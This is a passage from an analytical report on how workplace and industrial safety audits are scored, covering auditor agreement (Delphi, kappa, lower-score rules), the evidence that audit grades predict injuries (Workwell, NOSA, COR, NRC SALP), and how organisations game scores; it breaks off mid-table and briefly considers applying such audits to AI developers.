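Auditors can each write down a score and their reasons for it before they discuss anything. Otherwise the first person to speak may influence the others, and apparent agreement between four auditors may reflect only one auditor's opinion.

The best-known evidence that people conform to a group's judgement comes from Solomon Asch's experiments, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Asch asked volunteers which of three lines matched a fourth in length. When the other people in the room, who were all working with him, gave the same wrong answer, the volunteers gave a wrong answer about 37% of the time. People who judged the lines alone hardly ever made a mistake. If one other person gave the right answer, the volunteers' errors fell by about three-quarters. Audit evidence is much more ambiguous than the length of a line, so auditors may have more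 reason to doubt themselves, but they can also ask their colleagues to explain their reasoning.

Rank makes this worse. Torrance (1954), in *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decision Making in Permanent and Temporary Three-Man Groups*, gave problems to US bomber crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews were less likely to accept the right answer when the gunner, who had the lowest rank, knew it than when the pilot knew it. A junior auditor who has spent two days on the night shift could be in a similar position. Besides collecting scores privately, a lead auditor can give their own view last and ask the most junior person to speak first.

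The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps participants anonymous throughout. A facilitator collects everyone's scores and reasons and sends back a summary without names. Each participant revises their score or explains why they won't. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the scores stop changing, and the facilitator usually takes the median score from the last round.

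*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. By the end, the highest was little more than twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the experts had converged on the right number. People may move towards the median only because it is the median, so the facilitator should pass on reasons as well as scores.

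Better evidence comes from questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. It was more accurate than a simple average of independent estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Most of these studies involved forecasts or factual estimates, so they are only indirect evidence about audits.

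Delphi probably isn't worth using for a routine audit, because it takes several rounds and a team of two can't be anonymous. Auditors can instead write down their scores before discussing them, which takes a few minutes and should prevent much of the same harm. Delphi makes more sense when a large panel has to settle a difficult and important grade, such as how well an AI developer would handle a dangerous capability it has never encountered.

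### Should the lower score win?

The best argument for the lower-score rule is that the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the lower grade is right, $H$ the cost of grading too high and $L$ the cost of grading too low. The lower grade is the better choice when $pH > (1-p)L$, or

$$p > \frac{L}{H+L}$$

If grading too high is nine times as bad as grading too low, auditors should choose the lower grade whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. That ratio is plausible for management of change at a chemical plant, where grading too low means extra paperwork and a second visit, while grading too high could leave a dangerous weakness in place. It may also be plausible for AI developers whose models could cause severe harm, but it is much less plausible for something like the format of a training record.

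The auditor with the lower score may also have seen something that the other one missed. Suppose a plant skips the risk assessment for one change in ten. An auditor who samples ten changes has about a 35% chance of finding nothing wrong ($0.9^{10}$). If a colleague has found a skipped assessment, that clean sample does little to offset the finding. The company also holds most of the evidence, so a rule that resolves doubt against the company gives it a reason to produce more.

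The main objection is that the rule lets the strictest auditor decide without having to persuade anyone. It also combines badly with floors. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of error on each of six elements gave a borderline company a 26% chance of wrongly failing. With two such auditors, whose errors are independent, and the lower-score rule, this rises to

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

Under the higher-score rule it would be only 1.5%. But suppose one element is below the floor and each auditor has a 20% chance of missing this. The lower-score rule would then miss the weakness 4% of the time, and the higher-score rule 36% of the time. So the choice depends on how bad it is to miss a weakness compared with failing a sound company.

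Giving the lower grade is easier to defend when evidence is mixed than when auditors disagree. If an anchor requires every department to follow a procedure and one doesn't, the company hasn't met the anchor, so the lower grade is correct. But when two auditors disagree about how good the hazard reports are, the lower grade is not necessarily more accurate. A sensible compromise is to discuss the disagreement, gather more evidence if there is time, and then use the lower score for elements where a missed weakness could be disastrous and the median for the rest. Auditors should agree on these rules before they see any evidence, because once the scores are known, everyone can work out which rule produces the result they want.

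### Why auditors should keep their first scores

Whatever rule they use, auditors should keep the scores and reasons they wrote down before the discussion, because the final scores don't show how they disagreed. In the six-element example, a final total of 19 could arise in two ways. One auditor may have given both higher scores, for a total of 20, and the other both lower ones, for a total of 18, which would suggest that the first is generally more lenient. Or each may have given one higher and one lower score, for a total of 19 each. In that case neither auditor alone would have passed the company, but the higher-score rule would pass it with 20.

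First scores also make it possible to check whether the discussions work. If the final grade matches the lead auditor's first score in nearly every dispute, the others may be deferring too easily. If different teams repeatedly disagree about the same element, its anchor is probably unclear and needs rewriting. Measuring how often auditors agree also requires the scores from before they talked, since afterwards they agree almost by definition.

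A score is of limited use to the next team without the reasons for it. SM ICG values a standard evaluation tool partly because it records who did what and what they found. SM ICG also suggests recording the size of each sample, how representative it was, and whether a breach resulted from unclear regulatory guidance. With such notes, next year's auditors of the chemical plant could see that the dispute over hazard identification depended on three reports out of 40, and look there first.

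A company that fails could use a recorded split between auditors to challenge the result, and auditors who expect this may write down safer scores or informally agree on them beforehand. One solution is to keep the first scores in the auditors' own files, where a reviewer or an appeal panel can see them, and give the company the final grade with reasons. If the final grade depended on a tie-breaking rule, the auditors should say so in the report, since the company would otherwise believe that they had agreed.

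## Do the scores measure how well safety is managed?

Researchers can also use the scores that auditors write down before they confer to test the audit itself. They can compare the scores to see whether a company's grade depends on who gave it, and can check the grades against the company's later injury record. Few have done so. Bigelow and Robson considered a systematic review of the evidence in 2005, but found so few good studies that they wrote a narrative review instead.

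The tests concern inter-rater reliability, defined earlier, and three other properties. Internal consistency is the degree to which companies that do well on one question within an element also tend to do well on the others. Content validity is how fully the criteria cover what the audit is supposed to measure. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast later safety outcomes.

Suppose a refinery's auditors asked only about handrails, hard hats and wet floors. They might agree on nearly every answer, so reliability would be high. A refinery that looked after its handrails would probably look after its floors too, so internal consistency would also be high. But content validity would be poor because the questions would leave out fires and explosions, and the scores would not help predict those disasters even if they predicted sprained ankles.

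In 2010 the two researchers updated their review and identified 17 audit methods. They found evidence of content validity for five of them, formal tests of inter-rater reliability for three, and a statistical test of scores against outcomes for one. Nobody had repeated an audit after a short interval to see whether the score stayed the same.

### How often do auditors agree?

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of judgements on which two auditors agree. This can be misleading, because two auditors who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by chance. Suppose two auditors each decide whether a company meets 100 criteria:

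| | Second auditor: met | Second auditor: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor: met | 82 | 8 |
| First auditor: not met | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 criteria out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them marked 90 criteria as met, and two people who handed out 90 passes and 10 fails at random would agree on 82% of criteria on average ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

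$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value matters in practice because the second auditor would have passed eight of the ten criteria that the first told the company to fix. If each auditor had passed only 50 criteria and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68.

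For grades with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. They generally want a reliability coefficient of at least 0.70. The studies that Bigelow and Robson review mostly fall well short of that:

| Audit method | Who scored | Workplaces | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diekemper and Spartz, modified | A Finnish researcher and local company staff in the US | 6 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
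| Diekemper and Spartz, modified | The same researcher and his students in Finland | 3 | 0.36 to 0.83 |
| MISHA, the researcher's own method | The researcher and people who worked at the company | 1 | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Universal Assessment Instrument | Two expert auditors | 4 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

The researcher Kuusisto agreed more closely with his students than with company staff. Shared training probably improves agreement, but it may also teach people to make the same mistakes. With MISHA, he agreed most with the managing director, who was also the safety manager, and least with the employees' safety representative.

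The disagreement between two auditors using the Universal Assessment Instrument is the hardest to dismiss. Both had helped to design the instrument, and both had doctorates and more than 15 years' experience. They spent a day at each workplace and scored it from 0 to 5 on 102 clauses, without discussing their scores. Their average scores differed by 0.40 points at one workplace and 0.47 at another, but the stricter auditor at one was the more lenient at the other, so adjusting one auditor's scores by a fixed amount wouldn't have fixed the problem. They attributed the differences partly to the short visits and the six-point scale.

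Auditors of high-hazard sites seem to agree more often, but nobody had tested this formally. At the ammonia storage facility mentioned earlier, the two auditors' scores were within one point of each other 85% of the time, on a scale from 0 to 10. This is weaker evidence of agreement if most scores fell in a narrow range, because two auditors who picked 5, 6 or 7 at random would be within a point of each other 78% of the time.

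At a marine terminal in California, two teams scored 140 attributes from 1 to 7, and their averages differed by less than 0.3 points in six of the seven modules. The teams gave identical scores to 65 attributes, compared with about 42 in simulations of random scoring. If those counts cover all 140 attributes, agreement beyond chance, calculated in the same way as kappa, is only about 0.23. Averages can agree even when individual scores don't, because one team's higher scores on some attributes offset its lower scores on others. The close averages are reassuring for anyone who needs only the average, but a manager deciding which attribute to fix has to rely on the individual scores.

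The Institute for Work & Health's *OHS management audits differ in what they assess and how* (2009) describes a study of 17 audits used in Ontario. The organisations behind the more comprehensive audits named consistency between auditors as one of their main challenges. The researchers suggested giving trainee auditors feedback on their scores, writing down the rules for deciding doubtful cases, and measuring consistency continually.

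### Consistent questions and complete criteria

Internal consistency is easier to study, because it needs only one auditor per site. Ontario's Workwell audit had 122 items in 17 elements. Researchers measured its consistency with the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, which suits items with two possible marks. For an element with $k$ items,

$$r = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

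where $p_j$ is the share of firms that pass item $j$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the firms' totals. If the items have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances and the coefficient is 0. If firms tend to pass or fail items together, their totals spread out and the coefficient rises towards 1. In the Workwell data it was at least 0.83 for every element, which is high. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that go together, also supported the division into elements.

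This is evidence that the items in each element measure something in common, but that may not be the quality of safety management. An auditor who likes a firm's managers may score every item leniently, which also makes the item scores rise and fall together. Internal consistency can't separate the element's true quality ($T$) from the auditor's leniency ($a$) in the earlier formula for a score. A consistency of 0.83 is therefore compatible with poor agreement between auditors.

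Researchers can check an audit's content validity by comparing it with a published standard. In *Something might be missing from occupational health and safety audits*, Robson, Macdonald and colleagues (2010) compared five Ontario audits with a Canadian standard for safety management systems. On average, the audits covered 74% of the standard fully or partly. According to the Institute for Work & Health, they did well on hazards and emergency preparedness but were weaker on targets, documentation, management review and internal audit, which should show whether the rest of the system is working.

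Gaps can be much more serious when an audit moves to a new industry. The International Safety Rating, which awards up to five stars, came mainly from the American steel industry. Its publisher's president wrote a mining version with almost 1,000 questions. Critics found that this version missed major mining hazards while covering minor ones in detail. It awarded 260 points for setting standards and having procedures to maintain them, but only 40 for whether auditors saw people following the rules.

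### Do higher scores mean fewer injuries?

Researchers used the same Workwell audits to test whether the results predicted firms' later workers' compensation claims. They studied 1,240 firms that had completed one or two audits between 2007 and 2010, using negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more between firms than chance alone would produce. They could not establish that the scores predicted later claims, and they warned decision-makers not to treat audit scores as leading indicators (early signs of future safety) without supporting data.

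This result is a serious problem for anyone who uses scores to identify dangerous firms. Audits may still be useful, because they can lead firms to fix problems. A firm that scores badly on machine guarding and then buys guards may have fewer injuries than one that scored slightly better and did nothing. The more problems auditors get firms to fix, the less accurately the original scores will predict injuries.

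The best-known earlier evidence is *Safety in South African mines* (Eisner and Leger, 1988), which found that reported injury rates had fallen rapidly while death rates in underground gold and coal mines had stayed about the same for a decade. Deaths are much harder to leave out of the records than minor injuries. Eisner and Leger found no evidence that mines had become safer, and suspected that managers were reporting fewer of the injuries that occurred.

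A companion paper from the same year compared star ratings with accident rates at 33 mines. Bigelow and Robson report that the correlations with death rates were −0.14 in 1985 and −0.23 in 1986, so mines with more stars tended to have slightly lower death rates. The correlations with injury rates were close to zero, at 0.07 and 0.02. None of the four correlations was statistically significant.

But the study could easily have missed a real relationship. With 33 sites, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.34 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation was −0.23, the study had only about a one in four chance of detecting it, and a good chance would have required nearly 150 sites. The star ratings also varied too little to show a relationship clearly. In 1986, 58% of mines had five stars and another 27% had four, although several five-star mines regularly had several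 deaths a year. Five stars required at least 90% in every element. Eisner and Leger thought this was close to perfection for any mine, so they suspected that the auditors were biased.

Measurement error weakens correlations further. If $\rho$ is the true correlation between the quality of safety management and the underlying injury rate, researchers can expect to observe about

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho \sqrt{R_S R_I}$$

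where $R_S$ and $R_I$ are the reliabilities of the scores and of the recorded injury rates, meaning the shares of their variation that reflect real differences. With a true correlation of −0.5 and reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be about −0.22. So the weak correlations in the mines could mean that safety management mattered little, or that it mattered a lot and the stars measured it badly. Either way, someone choosing a mine to work in would have learned little from its stars.

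A later South African study was more favourable. Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, surveyed 234 manufacturers that had ratings from the National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) between 1997 and 1999. He counted only deaths and permanently disabling injuries, because companies find these hardest to hide. The companies reported 107 disabling injuries, when the national rate for manufacturing would have produced 419, and 29 deaths, when it would have produced about 38. The rates per 10,000 workers a year were:

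| Rating | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Three stars or fewer | 1.19 | 10.0 |
| Four stars | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Five stars | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| NOSCAR, an elite grade above five stars | 0 | 2.43 |

Hedlund calls the stars a sound but imperfect predictor of injury rates. This seems too generous, because the stars depend partly on injuries. To get five stars, a company needed at least 91% for its safety programme and no more than one disabling incident per 200,000 hours worked, usually over the past year. NOSCAR companies also had to have no deaths to qualify, so their perfect record is partly a result of the rules. The other companies had 29 deaths, only slightly fewer than the 32 or so expected at the national rate. A better test would compare later injuries with the programme score alone.

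The comparison with national rates has problems too. Companies chose whether to join, and safer ones may have been keener to join. Companies could also let their rating lapse after a death, which would remove some of the worst years from the figures. Hedlund tried to correct for this by filling in missing ratings. Companies with low ratings were also less likely to return the questionnaire. But the national figures left out contractors, whom NOSA counted, and this difference probably made rated companies look worse than they were.

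### Injuries at COR-certified firms

The studies of COR, the Canadian certificate described earlier, deal with selection more carefully. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018), in *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, matched certified firms in Alberta with uncertified ones of similar size, industry and injury risk. As the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* explains, injury rates were falling at both kinds of firm, so the study compared how fast they fell. Suppose the rate at certified firms fell from 5 to 3 injuries per 100 workers, while the rate at similar uncertified firms fell from 5 to 3.5. The certified firms' rate would be 60% of its old level and the others' 70%, so researchers would estimate that certification was associated with a 14% lower rate ($0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$).

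In Alberta, injuries that kept people off work were 14% lower at certified firms between 2001 and 2015. But disabling injuries, which also include those that led only to lighter duties, were just 3% lower. McLeod and colleagues think that certified firms may have been better at finding modified work for injured employees. Part of the 14% could therefore reflect how firms dealt with injuries after they happened.

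Results from other provinces also favour certified firms. The Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries than those* (2016) reports that certified firms in British Columbia had 12 to 17% fewer serious injuries per worker. IHSA's *New study confirms the COR™ standard's big health and safety benefits* (2022) reports 28% lower injury rates for certified firms in Ontario construction, though IHSA grants the certificates and so has an interest in the result.

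Matching can't remove every difference between firms. A new manager who takes safety seriously may apply for a certificate and also buy better ladders, and any drop in injuries may be due to the ladders. McLeod and colleagues therefore say that the audits identify safer firms, but warn against concluding that certification made them safer. Alberta's certified firms could also get up to 20% off their insurance premiums for reducing claim costs, which gave them a reason to discourage claims as well as prevent injuries.

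A certificate is also a cruder measure than a score. The link mentioned earlier between lower COR scores and higher injury rates is the best evidence that the scores contain useful information, but that comparison covers only certified firms, which all scored between 80% and 100%. For small employers, who had their own version of the audit, neither the score nor the certificate was clearly linked to injuries. Almost half of their audits scored 100%, so the scores do little to distinguish one firm from another.

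COR scores seem to be related to everyday injuries at larger firms, but Workwell scores had no detectable relationship with them. The difference may be due to the audits, the firms or the sample sizes. The Alberta researchers matched more than 14,000 certified firms, so they could detect much smaller effects. Findings on safety management certificates more widely are also divided. *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions*, a 2024 review, cites twelve works that associate the certificates with better safety performance and ten that do not.

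### Grades from a board of experts

In all these schemes, one auditor or a small team decided the scores. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power stations, gave the job to a board of its senior staff. It started its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP) in 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every 18 months, a board reviewed a plant's inspection reports, operating problems and breaches of the rules, and agreed on a grade for each area of the plant's work. By the mid-1990s, the four areas were operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. Category 1 meant superior performance, category 2 good and category 3 acceptable.

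Several experienced board members took part in each decision, and they had far more evidence than an auditor can collect in a two-day visit. But they read the same inspection reports, so their agreement couldn't show whether another board would have given the same grades. To find out, the NRC would have needed two boards to grade the same plants separately. The evidence also included past incidents, as it does for the NOSA stars, so good grades would tend to go with good records even if the boards couldn't predict what would happen next.

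Utilities complained that the grades were subjective and that the NRC's regional offices applied different standards. They cared a great deal about the grades because investors and state regulators used them to judge how well a company was run. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had been too slow to make the owners of troubled plants fix problems that its inspectors already knew about. The NRC came to accept that its assessments were too subjective and unpredictable, and did not always focus on what mattered most for safety.

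The NRC suspended SALP in 1998 and introduced the Reactor Oversight Process at all plants in 2000. Plants now report indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC gives each indicator and inspection finding a colour. For many findings, the colour depends on how much the problem increases the estimated chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million per year is green, and an increase of more than one in ten thousand is red, with white and yellow in between. A company that disagrees can challenge the calculation, which is easier than challenging a board's overall impression.

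The drawback was that the NRC stopped grading the general quality of a plant's management. It assumed that serious management weaknesses would show up in the indicators and inspection findings. The assumption is reasonable, but such signs can come late. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the indicators were green until workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel.

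SALP's history suggests that agreement among a few experts is too weak a basis for grades that outsiders use to make financial decisions and judge reputations, at least if nobody checks whether other experts would agree. It is not evidence that experts can't recognise a badly run plant.

American nuclear companies also grade one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 in response to the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and give it a grade from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades confidential but shares them with the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

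INPO's evaluators know from their own work how a plant should run, and staff may be franker with them than with a regulator who can fine their employer and publish the result. But because the grades are secret, independent researchers can't easily check them against later events. Unplanned shutdowns at American plants fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, which is consistent with INPO having made a difference. But every plant was under both INPO and the NRC, so there was no comparison group, and an industry-wide fall wouldn't show that well-run plants got better grades than badly run ones. Even if INPO and SALP had given plants similar grades, that wouldn't have been independent confirmation, because both sets of grades would have reflected many of the same incidents.

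### Can expert agreement stand in for outcome data?

Many rubrics use consensus-based criteria, which designers choose because experts agree on them, not because anyone has shown that they predict accidents. There is a good argument for this, since experts have read accident investigations and have often seen how a rushed change or an ignored warning leads to harm. We don't need a statistical study to know that a chemical plant should assess the risks of a new process before starting it. If designers waited for outcome data on every criterion, they would have almost no criteria to use.

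Wide consultation also catches omissions. A panel of mining engineers, union officials and inspectors would probably have noticed that the International Safety Rating left out major mining hazards. The Universal Assessment Instrument has some of the best content validity of any audit that Bigelow and Robson reviewed, because its designers consulted widely. They reviewed 13 standards and guides and drew on four of them, one of which had been through three rounds of a modified Delphi process. Experts from labour, industry, government and universities then reviewed a late draft. The finished instrument had 27 elements and 486 criteria.

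Two of this instrument's own designers agreed on what to look for, but their ratings of how well each company was doing it agreed poorly, with kappas between 0.12 and 0.28. The experts' agreement about the criteria therefore didn't guarantee that different auditors would give similar scores.

Agreeing on criteria also doesn't settle how much weight each should get. In one study, researchers used the Diekemper and Spartz audit on 11 companies in two industries and compared those with high and low accident rates. The low-accident companies scored higher in seven out of ten comparisons. This is weak evidence for the audit as a whole, because a result at least this good would occur by luck about 17% of the time if the scores were worthless and the comparisons independent. But two of the audit's five sections, on hazard control and on accident investigation and reporting, clearly separated the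 two groups. The other sections may matter less than the designers thought, or auditors may find them harder to score. Experts could not have found this difference between sections just by agreeing that all five belonged in the audit. Bigelow and Robson suggest building a database of scores and injuries to help set the weights.

Experts can also make the same mistakes. If 50 specialists trained on the same textbooks and studied the same few famous accidents, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent opinions. This is especially a risk in a new field, where experts have seen few accidents and may be guessing which precautions would have prevented them.

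Expert agreement is therefore a good reason to include management of change in a rubric, but not to believe that a company graded 4 on it is safer than one graded 3. That conclusion would hold only if auditors applied the anchors in the same way and the difference between the grades corresponded to a difference in risk.

### Why injury claims can't settle the question

Injury claims are a reasonable test of whether an audit predicts falls, cuts and strained backs, but a poor test of whether it predicts explosions, which have different causes. A refinery can prevent most cuts with gloves and guards and still have a badly designed relief valve. So neither the null result from Workwell nor the better results from COR show whether audits predict disasters.

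Counting the disasters themselves doesn't work either. Suppose a country has 100 chemical plants, and auditors correctly identify 50 of them as well run and 50 as badly run. A well-run plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, and a badly run one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Over ten years, the expected number of disasters is

$$50 \times 10 \times 0.0001 + 50 \times 10 \times 0.001 = 0.55$$

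and the chance of no disaster at all is about $e^{-0.55}$, or 58%. So even though the auditors are right, and half the plants are ten times as dangerous as the rest, the most likely result is that researchers would have nothing to compare. The same silence would greet a worthless audit. And if a disaster did happen at one of the well-run plants, critics might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the auditors had failed.

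Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by comparing audit scores with calculated risk. One method for chemical plants, MANAGER, gives an average plant a score of 1, with higher scores for worse management. Two very similar plants that handled chlorine and sulphur dioxide scored 0.9 and 1.7. A separate calculation put the yearly risk to an individual at 1 in 100,000 at 290 metres from the plant with the better score and 400 metres from the other. The plant with the better score also had fewer injuries. These results are encouraging, but with only two plants, an audit that scored at random would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

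Another option is to count precursors, which are small failures that could have become disasters, such as pipe leaks. They are much more common than disasters, and their causes are closer to those of disasters than the causes of cuts and bruises are. When researchers compared scores from PRIMA, another audit for chemical plants, with leak rates at six European sites, they found no relationship. They did find a strong relationship between the scores and the accidents that staff reported in a questionnaire. But the sites had defined leaks differently, and six sites are too few to support much of a conclusion. A larger study with one definition of a leak would test such audits much better than either injury claims or explosions.

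The problem is worse for AI developers. Their staff work mostly in offices, so injury claims are a very poor measure of the risks from their models, and there are too few frontier developers for a study like the one in Alberta. Researchers could count precursors, such as models released before safety tests had finished, but developers would have to agree on what to count and report it honestly.

Inter-rater reliability is easier to test, because two teams can score the same developer separately without waiting for harm to occur. Low agreement would limit how closely the scores could track risk, although high agreement wouldn't prove that they do. If the reliability of the scores were 0.2, their correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome could not be expected to exceed $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45.

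## How can an organisation raise its score without becoming safer, and what prevents it?

A company can raise its score by managing hazards better or by looking better to its auditors. Raising a score without reducing risk is called gaming. Gaming only pushes scores up, whereas chance errors raise some and lower others. Companies have more reason to game an audit when more money depends on the result.

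Raising a score without becoming safer is an example of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If nobody rewards a chemical plant for its score, a large number of hazard reports is a fair sign that staff look for hazards. Once a bonus depends on the score, the manager may demand two reports a month from every worker, and the number of reports will rise whether or not anyone has looked for hazards.

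In the earlier formula for a score, gaming adds a term $b$:

$$S = T + b + g + a + e$$

Gaming, unlike leniency that all auditors share, can change how companies rank, because companies have the most reason to game an audit when real improvement is expensive. Suppose two plants each need two more points to pass. One is nearly good enough and can earn them with $5,000 of training. The other would have to spend $200,000 on engineers, but a consultant offers to write impressive documents for $10,000. The first plant trains its staff, the second buys the documents, and both pass.

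The first plant did become safer, so attaching a reward to a score can work. A countermeasure only has to make faking an improvement harder than making it.

People can tick boxes in good faith, meeting the wording of a criterion but not its purpose. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because staff come to see a departure from safe practice as normal once it has happened a few times without harm. They base this on three disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and acknowledge that such cases can't establish how often drift ends badly. If they are right, catching deliberate cheating will solve only part of the problem.

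### What a certificate is worth

Alberta gives insurance rebates of up to 20% only to COR-certified employers that cut their claim costs below a predicted target, so employers have a clear reason to want to pass the audit. An employer that would otherwise pay 200,000 dollars a year could lose a rebate of up to 40,000 dollars if the auditor's total is 79% rather than 80%.

In April 2010 Alberta's acting auditor general, Merwan Saher, reported on how the province enforced its safety laws. His staff looked at 3,392 orders that inspectors had given to employers over five months in 2007 and 2008. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Alberta OHS under fire*, 109 of the orders were still open a year later, despite repeated inspections. The 63 employers involved had 31,000 workers in total, and their average rate of disabling injuries was three to four times the national average. The Alberta Federation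 of Labour's *Ratchet up workplace safety enforcement* quotes Saher as saying that half of the employers that persistently failed to comply still held a valid COR.

This is embarrassing for the scheme, but it isn't evidence that certificates are worthless. The 63 employers had almost 500 workers each on average, and if large employers are more likely to seek certificates, it may be unsurprising that half of the 63 had them. The trade magazine Canadian Occupational Safety points out that, according to the same report, certified employers as a group had reduced their injury rates more than other employers, complied with orders faster and needed fewer repeat inspections.

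The finding does expose a gap between the province's enforcement records and its certification records. The province issued the certificates and also knew which employers had ignored its orders for a year. Comparing the two records before renewing a certificate would take little effort, and an employer can't improve its enforcement record by rewriting its manual.

Enforcement records also have weaknesses. In a follow-up, the auditor general's office found that some officials had given employers several extensions to fix the same problem, Canadian Occupational Safety reports. An order with a new deadline is no longer overdue, so extensions can reduce the number of overdue orders while the hazards remain. The follow-up also covered a recommendation that the department obtain assurance over the work of COR auditors, according to OHS Insider. The Auditor General of Alberta (2016) repeated another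 recommendation, that the department improve how it plans and reports on its safety programmes.

### Documents written for the audit

The easiest way to gain points is often to add documentation. A company can turn each criterion in the rubric into a paragraph of its manual, so that the manual matches the anchors almost word for word.

An organisation can also combine an elaborate management system with poor practice without intending to deceive anyone. In September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and interrupted gas supplies across Victoria. The Royal Commission that investigated the disaster called Esso's detailed management system repetitive, circular and impenetrable, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*. Clarke (2000) adds that the system had become an end in itself. The operators had no training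 in the hazard that caused the explosion and no current operating procedures for it.

Auditors can counter gaming by testing whether controls operate, which SM ICG's third and fourth levels already require. At a plant like Longford, an auditor could ask an operator what to do if a pump stops and won't restart, then compare the answer with the written procedure. A well-written procedure doesn't help if the operator has never seen it. The auditor could also check when staff created the records, since twelve monthly inspection forms filled in on the same afternoon are evidence that staff prepared them for the audit.

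Such tests take longer than reading documents, and they need auditors who know the industry. Only someone who understood the danger of very cold metal would have thought to ask about the pump. The evidence for these tests is also indirect, because the right question is easy to identify after an explosion. An auditor with two days on site beforehand might have asked about something else.

Artificial intelligence has made convincing documents even easier to produce. The British Safety Council, which runs the five-star audit described earlier, also gives out yearly awards. In 2025 it received 874 applications, and 90% earned at least a pass. That year it stopped asking applicants to attach supplementary evidence, and its adjudicators judged written answers of up to 600 words. The Council's *International Safety Awards 2025 Chief Adjudicator's Report* (2025) warns that a small number of applicants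 used AI to generate "formulaic, theoretical, textbook answers". The Council plans to identify such answers and mark them down.

A penalty for AI-sounding prose would mainly catch careless applicants. Someone who gave a chatbot a few real details about the site, or told it to invent some, could get an answer full of the specific examples that adjudicators reward. The penalty could also hurt honest applicants who write stiffly, perhaps because English isn't their first language. The Council's underlying complaint is that the answers said little about how anyone managed safety at the site, and it can mark them down for that whether or not a chatbot wrote them. To find out whether a good answer is true, the Council would need evidence from outside the text, such as a call to a randomly chosen supervisor.

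### Chosen samples and rehearsed interviews

Checking what a company does in practice doesn't help much if the company chooses which examples the auditors see. Suppose a refinery made 200 equipment changes last year and skipped the risk assessment for 40 of them. If its managers choose ten files for the auditors, they can easily choose ten that have risk assessments. If the auditors draw ten at random from the full list, the chance that all ten have one is about 10%. Random selection takes almost no extra effort, but it requires a complete list, so the auditors should check the list against records the managers didn't prepare for them, such as purchase orders.

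A facility can also influence a review of its earlier audits if it supplies them. Lamar University's *Job Aid* tells teams assessing safety culture in the offshore industry to review earlier audits from all available sources, but the facility provides the selected audits. A regulator or head office could send its own copies directly to the team, which would make it harder for the facility to leave out an embarrassing audit.

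Companies can prepare employees for an audit as well as files. Managers can hand out cards with the safety policy on them or send the most articulate employees to be interviewed. Auditors can respond by choosing interviewees from the payroll, including night workers and contractors, and by asking about events instead of rules. An answer to "What did you last report, and what happened next?" is harder to rehearse than an answer to "How do you report a hazard?", because the auditor can check it against the report.

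Unannounced visits may not find more problems than announced ones, even though they should make preparation harder. In a randomised trial in Danish hospitals, which Lars Ehlers and colleagues published in 2017, unannounced inspections were no better at detecting problems. Perhaps hospitals can't fix deep problems in the few weeks before an announced inspection. If so, surprise would matter more for things that staff can quickly tidy up. Key people may also be away during a surprise visit, and a dangerous site may have to give visitors safety training before they can enter. Auditors can get much of the benefit of surprise by announcing the date but choosing the files, shifts and interviewees after they arrive.

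### Cheap points

A company can also gain points honestly but in the wrong place. Suppose the company from the earlier six-element example starts with the lower auditor's scores, a total of 18 out of 24. It needs 80% to pass. Its managers adopt a better template for incident reports and draw up a handsome yearly plan for internal audits. Nobody investigates incidents or checks controls any differently, but the auditors raise both elements from 3 to 4:

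| Element | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 4 | 4 |
| Hazard identification | 3 | 3 |
| Management of change | 1 | 1 |
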